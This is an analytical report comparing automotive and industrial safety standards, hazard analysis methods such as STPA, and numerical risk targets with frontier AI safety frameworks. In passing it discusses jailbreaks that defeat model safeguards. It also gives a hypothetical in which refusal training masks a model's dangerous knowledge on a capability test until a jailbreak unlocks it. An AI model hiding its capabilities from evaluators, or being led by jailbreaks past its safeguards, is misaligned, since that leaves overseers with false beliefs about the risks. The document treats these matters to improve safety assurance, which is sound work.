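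Area 3 is the difficult one because nobody can list the scenarios it contains. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the standard requires companies to evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. If a car drives n representative hours without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often such scenarios occur, but, as in the RAND calculation, showing that they are extremely rare takes an enormous number of hours. The standard offers 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes, however, that the standard doesn't provide the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. SOTIF is therefore more useful for organising the search for hazardous scenarios than for proving that the search is complete.

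The search is possible because it is limited to the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped routes at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside the mapped routes, but Uber left it to the operator to watch the weather.

Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to enforce all such limits itself. It should decline a trip that would take it outside its domain, and it needs to respond safely if a sudden change in conditions puts it outside anyway. Older definitions of safety could leave this out because a human operator, such as a pilot avoiding a storm, handled it by judgement.

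### UL 4600 and the duty to argue

UL, an American organisation best known for certifying electrical products, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was its lead technical contributor. He told the trade magazine Mobility Engineering, for its article *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that "we're standardizing the safety case" and not the product.

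A company that follows UL 4600 sets out claims about its vehicle, with arguments and evidence for them. One claim might be that the car perceives its surroundings well enough. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used the draft that UL put to a vote, the company must support this claim with at least the rates at which the car misses real objects and detects objects that aren't there. It may add other measures it finds relevant.

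The standard also contains long lists of *prompts*, topics the safety case has to address. A prompt about pedestrians who ignore crosswalks, for instance, would have required Uber to write down how its software handled them. The lists reduce the chance that a team forgets something but can't rule it out. The scope text in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", with teams expected to add their own items.

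A safety case can also go out of date. UL 4600 therefore requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether its claims still hold once the vehicles are in use. A company that claims its cars rarely pass within a metre of a cyclist, for example, would count how often they do. If the count exceeded the limit, the company would have to investigate and correct the car or the argument. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, complain that published examples often leave out why an indicator matters for safety. They propose further indicators to check whether the original ones work as expected. This seems sensible, because a count of close passes is little use if the sensors don't detect them.

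Both the company and independent assessors check conformance, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The assessors judge whether the argument is well made and complete. They don't apply a common safety target, because the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*.

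UL 4600 goes further than the ISO standards in other ways. Its definition of loss includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people and animals, and it strongly recommends adding up risks across the whole vehicle. Carmakers using ISO 26262 usually check one hazard at a time, so many tolerable risks could add up to an intolerable total unnoticed. But Koopman and Widen observe that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe", so two companies could both conform while accepting quite different numbers of deaths.

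### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and was programmed to move out of traffic after a collision of that kind.

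Pulling over is normally a safe way to reach what SOTIF calls a *minimal risk condition*, the state a vehicle should reach when it can't finish its trip. In this case, the attempt caused further injuries. Koopman and Widen, who discuss the crash without naming Cruise, reject the company's portrayal of it as an unforeseeable freak event. They argue that a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person. This is persuasive because the rule doesn't depend on predicting how the pedestrian came to be there.

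UL 4600 had been available for three and a half years by then, and the full SOTIF standard for sixteen months. Neither was compulsory. Even a company that follows SOTIF carefully can miss a dangerous scenario, so the crash alone doesn't prove that Cruise neglected either standard.

The consequences for Cruise had more to do with candour than with engineering. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended its driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The two sides disputed whether Cruise had shown officials the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024, it admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators, and a month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. A technical standard can require incident reports and independent assessment, but both depend on what the company discloses.

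Robotaxis also caused problems that would rarely be counted as crashes. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, often by stopping because the software couldn't handle the situation. Many cars once stopped together after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but delay an ambulance for someone else. Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to cover such effects, and they are right that an analysis limited to the car's own collisions would miss them.

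### Waymo's safety case and crash record

Waymo described UL 4600 in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), and in 2023 it published its own approach to building a safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, the phrase from ISO 26262. Waymo divides hazards into three layers, which cover the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, how the car behaves in traffic, and the running of the service, such as what happens to passengers when a car gets stuck. The company sets acceptance criteria across these layers and has reviewers assess how credible the arguments and evidence are. Outsiders can study the method, but they can't check whether each claim holds because Waymo has not published the complete safety case.

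They can check the crash record much better. According to Waymo, its cars had driven about 220.6 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of March 2026. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, with some of the differences taken from EVwire's reporting.

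| Crash type | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on these roads, but the 94% figure is based on only about three crashes. If serious crashes occur independently and the human benchmark is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be from 82% to 99%. The range for airbag crashes is narrower, about 77% to 86%, because there were more of them.

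Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* examined 736 crashes of automated cars and estimated that only about 22% were serious enough for a police report. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, because the other companies' mileage wasn't available. Cruise had 50 crashes of this kind, but nobody can tell whether that number is high without knowing how far its cars drove.

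The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 220.6 million miles, the rule of three would support only a claim that the rate is below 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still above the national rate in the RAND calculation. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorcycles, so it isn't a fair benchmark for city taxis. Analysts have raised a related limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

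Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in crash statistics. A human driver can pass stopped school buses for years without hitting a child. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into such cases in Austin. Regulators can treat this behaviour as a defect even if no one is hurt. Koopman and Widen note that the federal road safety agency has traditionally looked for specific dangerous patterns instead of asking whether a car is better than human drivers overall. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

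### What carries over to frontier AI

SOTIF's basic idea fits frontier AI well. A language model that explains how to make a weapon may have no fault in the ordinary sense, since it is doing what its training prepared it to do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, likens the frontier companies' concern with what a model can do to the carmakers' concern with intended behaviour. Prompt lists, performance indicators and independent assessment aren't specific to cars either, and an AI company could adopt them without waiting for new research.

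SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Tricking a chatbot into helping with a bioweapon is such an action, and this kind of misuse is the frontier companies' main worry. AI companies would therefore have to combine SOTIF with methods from security.

A bounded operating domain is harder to transfer to general-purpose models, which have no equivalent of a mapped route. ISO 26262 lets suppliers assess a part before they know which car it will go into, by stating assumptions about its use. McDermid and colleagues compare this with testing a model in isolation, but they found the approach difficult even for an electric motor, because one carmaker might fit a motor to each wheel and another a single motor to the rear axle. A model has far more possible uses. A hospital or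 bank that builds one product on a model can still define a domain for that product.

The missing context also makes test results hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues contrast engineering targets of perhaps one unsafe failure in a million hours with tests in which *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, succeed tens of percent of the time. They add that the significance of this gap depends on where people use the model; a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, for example, is a minor nuisance.

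Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because people have driven the same streets for decades and the police have recorded their crashes. But the baseline depends on which crashes are counted. The RAND report gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about 382 with an estimate of unreported ones, so a company could look twice as safe by comparing itself with the larger number. Waymo (2023) argued for comparing only events that human drivers would typically report. An AI company could build a similar baseline for medical advice or computer code, but not for an AI system that escapes its developers' control, because no human population does the same thing at a known rate.

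Road safety engineers also learn from frequent small harms. Waymo's roughly 155 injury crashes provide much more information than its three serious ones, and engineers can fix a weakness that caused a scraped bumper before it causes a death. AI companies can learn from minor failures too, but it's far from clear that those failures predict a catastrophe the way minor crashes help predict serious ones.

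An AI company has the advantage of volume. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a billion gives real help to a weapon maker, it would need three billion conversations without such a case, and a popular chatbot could reach that number. But the company would have to recognise every failure. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas a user who got dangerous help has good reason to hide it. The conversations also aren't independent trials, because someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it.

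## Hazard analysis: from OpenAI's Codex study to systems-theoretic methods

An AI company will find only the kinds of failure it knows to look for, no matter how many conversations it checks. Safety engineers decide what to look for through hazard analysis, a systematic way to find hazards and work out how they could arise. OpenAI had carried out a hazard analysis by 2021, about two years before any company published a frontier safety framework.

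### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained on public code to write programs from plain-English descriptions. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) explain how they assessed it as a service that sends code to outside users.

Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing what Codex could do. Engineers usually know what a pump can do before they ask how it might go wrong, but nobody knew what Codex could do. It coped with two or three interdependent variables and struggled with four or more. It failed at programs that run several processes at once, and did best when the task fitted into a single function. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

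OpenAI's researchers then looked for hazards from six sources: how people use the code, alignment, product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They thought the usual definitions of severity were too narrow for language models, so they added losses such as manipulation, discrimination and serious errors of judgement.

The ratings use the grid from MIL-STD-882E, with severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Severity and likelihood together determine what the company should do.

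| Rating | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: senior managers decide whether to take the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Tolerable once managers have looked at it |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Tolerable as it stands |

Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample entries. In one, Codex writes biased code, such as an application that treats everyone as either male or female. In another, a programmer's code contains a bug and Codex adds more defects when continuing it, which leaves security holes in the finished product. Both hazards were first rated 2B, "unacceptable". Controls such as usage policies, filters and automatic code checkers lowered the rating to 2C, which still requires a decision by upper management.

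The remaining entry is less convincing. It concerns people who use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems that only states could build before. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 1E because Codex couldn't write anything so large, then lowered it to 3E, citing limits on how much code users could request. Such limits might make a weapon harder to build, but they wouldn't make it less deadly. The likelihood was already at the bottom of the scale, so only the severity could be reduced, though both ratings lead to the same decision.

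All of these ratings are judgements, since there was little failure data. Khlaaf and colleagues say the size of each control's effect is an open question. Their wider list of pressing hazards includes lost jobs, uncertainty over who is liable for copied code, and programmers trusting the tool so much that they stop checking its work. To choose among controls, they recommend ALARP, the British rule that a company reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit.

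The Codex study cites both MIL-STD-882E and Leveson, so the charge of "little reference" to engineering sources doesn't apply to it. The scarcity of such references in the later frameworks is harder to excuse, because at least one leading company already had a method to build on.

### What the frameworks describe now

The frontier safety frameworks resemble the first half of the Codex method much more than the second. In the Codex study, capability tests helped rate a broad list of hazards, whereas in most frameworks the list is short and the test result itself triggers the safeguards. The companies draw up that list through the workshops, discussions and forecasts that Mylius found in their policies.

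A workshop can produce excellent ideas, but an outsider can't tell whether the participants considered and dismissed a missing danger or never thought of it. A reader of the Codex study, by contrast, can go through the six sources and ask why one has no entry. Mylius points out that the general risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization also call for identifying risks systematically.

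The companies can reasonably reply that their frameworks cover only a few catastrophes, and that a virologist's knowledge of how someone might make a pathogen is worth more than a well-designed form. Mylius accepts that once threat modelling has identified a hazard of particular concern, safety work should concentrate on preventing it. The companies may also do more internally than they publish. But this reply holds only if they picked the right catastrophes, and they picked them through the same kind of discussion.

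### Three older methods

A chemical tank with a cooling pump is enough to show how the traditional procedures differ.

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers start by listing the ways each part can fail, then work out what would follow. If the pump seizes, for example, the liquid overheats and the pressure in the tank rises.

*Fault tree analysis* starts with an unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the tank bursts only when the pump stops and the relief valve sticks, and these failures are independent, engineers can multiply their probabilities.

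In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team goes through the design with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and asks what could cause each deviation and what its effects would be. When considering "reverse flow", for example, the team might notice that hot liquid can run back into a storage tank.

Leveson and Thomas object that all three methods break a system into parts or chains of events and assume the pieces interact in simple, known ways. This approach works well for pumps and valves, but less well for a company that releases a dangerous model after everyone has followed the procedure. HAZOP probably comes closest to handling such a case, because a team can apply "no" or "late" to a test report as well as to a flow of liquid.

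### STPA applied to a release decision

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's STAMP model, has four steps. Suppose an AI company's engineers may not release a new model until the company's safety committee approves it.

The analysts begin by naming losses and hazards. One loss might be deaths in an attack with a biological weapon, and another might be criminals shutting down a hospital's computers. Public access to a model that gives effective help with such attacks is a hazard that could lead to either loss. The attacker's laboratory lies outside the system boundary because the company has no control over it.

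Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and information runs back up. The chief executive is at the top and sets the release schedule. The committee is one level down and can approve a release, refuse it or withdraw an earlier approval. The engineers below the committee put the model into service, and the model and its safeguards are at the bottom. The committee gets information from testers, who report on the model before release, and from a monitoring team, which looks for misuse afterwards. Drawing the diagram is already useful because it makes the analysts ask whether the monitoring team really reports to the committee or only to the engineers.

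In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask how it could create the hazard. STPA allows four possibilities. For "approve", they might be these:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee doesn't approve a repaired model, so an older one with a known jailbreak stays in public use |
| Given wrongly | The committee approves a model that gives effective help with attacks |
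| Mistimed | The committee approves the model before the engineers have installed its safeguards |
| Wrong duration | The approval stays in force after the monitoring team discovers that users can defeat the safeguards |

The first row is easy to overlook because a refusal looks like the cautious choice. The last row makes sense only if the analysts treat an approval as a permission that continues until someone withdraws it. Each row also yields a safety constraint. For example, the constraint from the third row is that the committee must not approve a model until the engineers confirm that its safeguards are running.

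The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, the circumstances that could lead to each unsafe command. For example, an approval could be wrongly given because of how a test is scored. The company's policy treats a model as dangerous if it answers 60% of the questions on a biology test correctly. The testers ask the new model 100 questions. Because the company has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, it refuses 70 of them, and it answers 20 of the other 30 correctly. The scoring software counts refusals as wrong answers, so the reported score is 20%.

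The committee concludes that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker and approves it. But the model correctly answered two thirds of the questions it attempted. A month after release, someone finds a jailbreak that gets the model to also answer the questions it had refused.

The approval was unsafe because the committee held a false belief about the model, even though nobody broke a rule and the software counted as its designers intended. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces a spacecraft's early engine shutdown to the same kind of mistake. The company could prevent such an approval by having testers report refusals separately and test a version of the model without refusal training.

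A false belief is only one place to look. Google's reliability engineers, in an article published by USENIX, a computing association, sort scenarios into four types. Applied to the committee, they would be:

- The committee has an accurate report but approves the model anyway to meet the launch date.
- The report is wrong, late or missing.
- The committee refuses approval, but the decision never reaches the engineers.
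- The engineers receive the decision but release a different version of the model.

### Three trials on AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Role of people | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| A model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | A doctor makes the final decision | A published paper and conversations with two people who built it |
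| An algorithm that sets insulin doses, under development in Canada | The system doses the patient without human approval | Regular meetings over eight months with two researchers |
| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | The artist uses the system as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |

The four steps carried over to all three systems, and the search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. The sepsis case alone produced 33 such actions: nine in collecting and processing data, twelve in building the model and twelve in using it at the bedside. In one, the warning system raises so many alarms that doctors stop paying attention.

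The sepsis case also shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. An alarm is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls them. A false alarm is then much more dangerous, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

Rismani and colleagues made two larger changes. They added scenarios in which retraining or new uses change what a system can do faster than its safeguards adapt, which is clearly relevant to frontier models. They also widened the definition of "loss" to include harm to such things as privacy, creativity and professional reputation. This change is more debatable, because a list that includes both a baby's death and damage to a doctor's reputation is of little use until someone ranks the entries.

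The image generators were hardest to analyse because people can use them for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, so they drew a narrower one around making and publishing a particular storyboard. This made the analysis workable but limited it to one use.

Rismani carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and expert opinion. The study shows that a trained analyst can use STPA on AI systems, but it can't show that STPA finds more than another method would. The researchers had earlier compared STPA with FMEA on image generators, and found STPA more structured and better at revealing causes in a company's own development process. Mylius later applied STPA to frontier AI and found technical, human and organisational causes that an unstructured analysis might miss, but worked from a published description instead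 of a real company's system.

### Google's reliability pilot

Google has more practical experience with STPA, although its engineers have used it mainly to prevent outages. They first tried it in 2020, according to Klein (2025), a Google engineer. In 2021, Falzone and Thomas published an account of a pilot study, summarised by Mylius, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The engineers found defects, and finding these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

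If "part-time" meant half-time, the whole pilot took five months of one engineer's work, which is little work for an analysis that could have prevented four major incidents. The number of incidents should be treated with some caution, because it is easier to decide that an analysis would have prevented an incident once the incident has happened, and because Thomas, who co-wrote the account, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

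Google's USENIX article describes a 2021 outage. A program called a rightsizer reduced the computing quota of any service that regularly used less than its share. For one important service, it received a usage figure that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone about it, so nobody intervened and the service went down.

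The rightsizer worked as designed. Its designers had worked hard on calculating quotas but much less on the usage figures behind them. Google's engineers say they often find this pattern, and that analyses taking "engineer-weeks" have since uncovered hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. The article gives no estimate of how many of those scenarios would have happened.

An AI company's release process has a similar weak point. The committee's voting rules may get a lot of attention while the test report, which every vote depends on, gets very little.

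### What STPA costs and what it can miss

The most common objection to STPA, and probably the weakest, is that it takes too much work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a small analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. The analysis took two facilitators and the programme's owner about 50 hours in total, and the presenters called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

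Learning the method is harder than those hours suggest. Holthaus recalls in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. Google's three-day course on the whole method filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who attended never tried STPA on their own systems. The Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses adapting the "pure" method to make it more practical for commercial software.

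A frontier AI company could hire experienced analysts instead of training its whole staff. Keeping the analysis up to date may be the greater burden, since every new model or tool can change the control structure. Mylius expects companies to reuse much of the work from one product to the next. That expectation is plausible but untested for frontier AI.

A more serious objection is that STPA depends on what its analysts think to include. In the safety committee example, a thief can copy the model's weights without anyone's approval. Asking the four questions about "approve" will never reveal this danger, because theft is not one of the committee's commands. The analysts first have to put the company's computer security into the diagram.

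Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts from different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers AI-specific prompts for finding causes, much as UL 4600 does for cars. Neither remedy guarantees completeness, but the objection applies at least as strongly to expert workshops, and a control structure has the advantage that an outsider can inspect it and point out what is missing.

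STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson considers this a strength, and Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide where data are scarce and the harm could be severe. But a company with 200 loss scenarios and ten engineers still has to decide where to start. Analysts can begin with the scenarios with the worst losses, but this doesn't help when most scenarios end in the same catastrophe. The Codex scheme at least required analysts to rate each hazard, even if their letter ratings were educated guesses. A company could sensibly use STPA to find the scenarios and a scheme like the Codex one to rank them.

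The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods is much more limited for AI than for older technologies. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method for details. A longer list of scenarios also isn't necessarily better, because the extra ones may be trivial. For AI, Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found the causes it identified, and Barrett and colleagues say there can't yet be evidence on whether their approach would work for AI with the full range of human abilities.

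An AI company could get better evidence with fairly little work. Mylius proposes that one or two people apply STPA to a single threat the company already worries about, record the hours they spend, and compare their results with the hazards the company had found by its existing methods.

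## Risk tolerance: capability thresholds compared with numerical safety targets

A company that has found and ranked its hazards still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft define this partly with numbers, such as the highest yearly chance of death that a plant may impose on people living nearby. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but don't quantify the risk.

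Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish two terms that writers on AI often conflate. *Risk tolerance* is the amount of risk that a society or a person is willing to bear. A *risk threshold* is the level above which someone has to act. Society sets the tolerance first, and engineers then derive thresholds from it for particular systems.

### Starr's two numbers and the American reactor goals

In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended numerical safety goals for reactors. Dozens of proposals followed. *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) suggested an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, because people accept about that much risk in everyday life. It suggested that designers aim for 10⁻⁸.

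Starr left this gap on purpose. Engineers can only estimate a reactor's risk from its design, and the estimate may be badly wrong. A plant designed for the low target should still stay under the upper bound even if the engineers missed something. Starr also wanted people living near a plant to receive benefits, since they would bear most of the risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West quote the lower target as 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million. The same mismatch appears in the abstract of Starr's paper, so they copied it accurately. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), a study for RAND, lists the target as 10⁻⁸, so the 0.1 is probably the mistake.

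Solomon and Nelson's bigger complaint was that Starr's upper bound is 10,000 times the design target. They thought so wide a gap might cancel the benefit of having a number. A plant could turn out 1,000 times more dangerous than its designers intended and still pass. The NRC's advisers set their upper limits at only five times their goals, according to the figures Solomon and Nelson list.

Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposals. The suggested limits on the yearly risk of death for someone living beside a reactor ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. One proposal allowed reactors to add 1% to the death rate of ten-year-old white girls, the lowest of any group. Another allowed extra radiation up to the difference in exposure between one part of the country and another. The researchers found that criteria differing by orders of magnitude could have equally plausible justifications, and they doubted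 that everyone would ever accept a single one.

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that compare a nuclear plant's risks with those people already face. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first goal comes to roughly 5 in 10 million a year. The goals are meant to guide the NRC's own regulation, and a plant doesn't lose its licence simply for missing one.

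### Britain's limits and the ALARP rule

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for the good of society, is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk between these limits may be tolerated, but only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

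A company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would grossly outweigh the benefit. This test comes from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, in which the Court of Appeal counted time and trouble as costs as well as money. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

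ALARP is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, it would prevent half a death a year. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth about £500,000 a year. If the safeguard cost £600,000 a year, an ordinary analysis would reject it, but ALARP would almost certainly require the company to install it.

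The upper limits rarely affect decisions. Construction workers, for example, had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public feeling often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, even though few people had died at them before.

HSE also regards the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site killing 50 or more people as intolerable when its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a study of the fuel and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam.

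### Aircraft and safety integrity levels

Aviation regulators expect each type of failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which is one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is one per billion hours. An AI company can't copy this calculation because it has no record of past catastrophes and no reliable count of the ways one could happen.

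The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 specify how reliably a protective function must work. Khlaaf and Myers West give the ranges for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown.

| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
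| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is one divided by the middle column. A shutdown system that fails once in 500 emergencies lets through one accident in 500, so it reduces the risk 500-fold and falls in SIL 2.

Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of risk thresholds, which is slightly imprecise because a SIL does not specify how many accidents are tolerable. Engineers need that figure, and an estimate of how often accidents would happen without the safety function, to work out which SIL the function needs.

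### Severity without frequency

OpenAI has two definitions of the harm it is trying to prevent. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers "systemic" risks. These include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in damage.

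The lower figures follow California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way but includes serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that killed 500 people would be a systemic risk in one OpenAI document but not severe harm in the other. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold to focus on the worst risks, and that its safeguards also address many smaller ones.

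The Californian figure happens to be close to HSE's figure for major industrial sites, and this makes the difference between them easy to see.

| Where the figure appears | Harm | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for a major industrial site | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | None given |
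| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | None given |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None given |

A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability. Under a threshold based on severity alone, a one in ten chance of 60 deaths counts the same as a one in a billion chance, though nobody would treat them alike. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so a court could dismiss the one in a billion risk, but the law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. A severity cut-off is still useful for deciding which dangers a company must study and report.

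The capability thresholds don't set a numerical limit on risk either. OpenAI links its "High" level in biology to a "significantly increased likelihood" of attacks but doesn't quantify the increase. Its "Critical" level for AI that improves itself does include a number. A model reaches that level if, for several months, progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. This measures speed, and OpenAI still has to judge how dangerous that speed would be.

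OpenAI's rules for accepting risk come closer to a risk threshold. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It won't release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but its framework doesn't give a number for those levels. It also records why it thinks a risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as having reached it.

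The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also leaves any numerical safety target to the companies. A company that signs it must define its own criteria for accepting systemic risks, justify them, and hold back a model that doesn't meet them. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, which the company defines by what a model can do. Adding estimates of risk is optional.

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a numerical risk tolerance. The shared elements that METR counted don't include one either, although an individual company's policy could still contain a number.

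### What a number would demand

Suppose people try to misuse a model 100 times a year, and without safeguards each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. That would cause an average of one catastrophe a year. If society will tolerate one in 1,000 years, the safeguards have to reduce the risk 1,000-fold, so they can fail against at most one attempt in 1,000. That failure rate is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

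A safeguard that fails against 20% of attempts, a rate in line with the jailbreak tests McDermid and colleagues describe, reduces the risk only fivefold. Catastrophes would fall from one a year to one every five years, which is not enough for the safeguard to qualify for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 years, so it can't use its track record to show that it meets the target. Testing the safeguards directly looks much easier. A company could run 3,000 tests in a day, and if the attempts were independent and none succeeded, the results would support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

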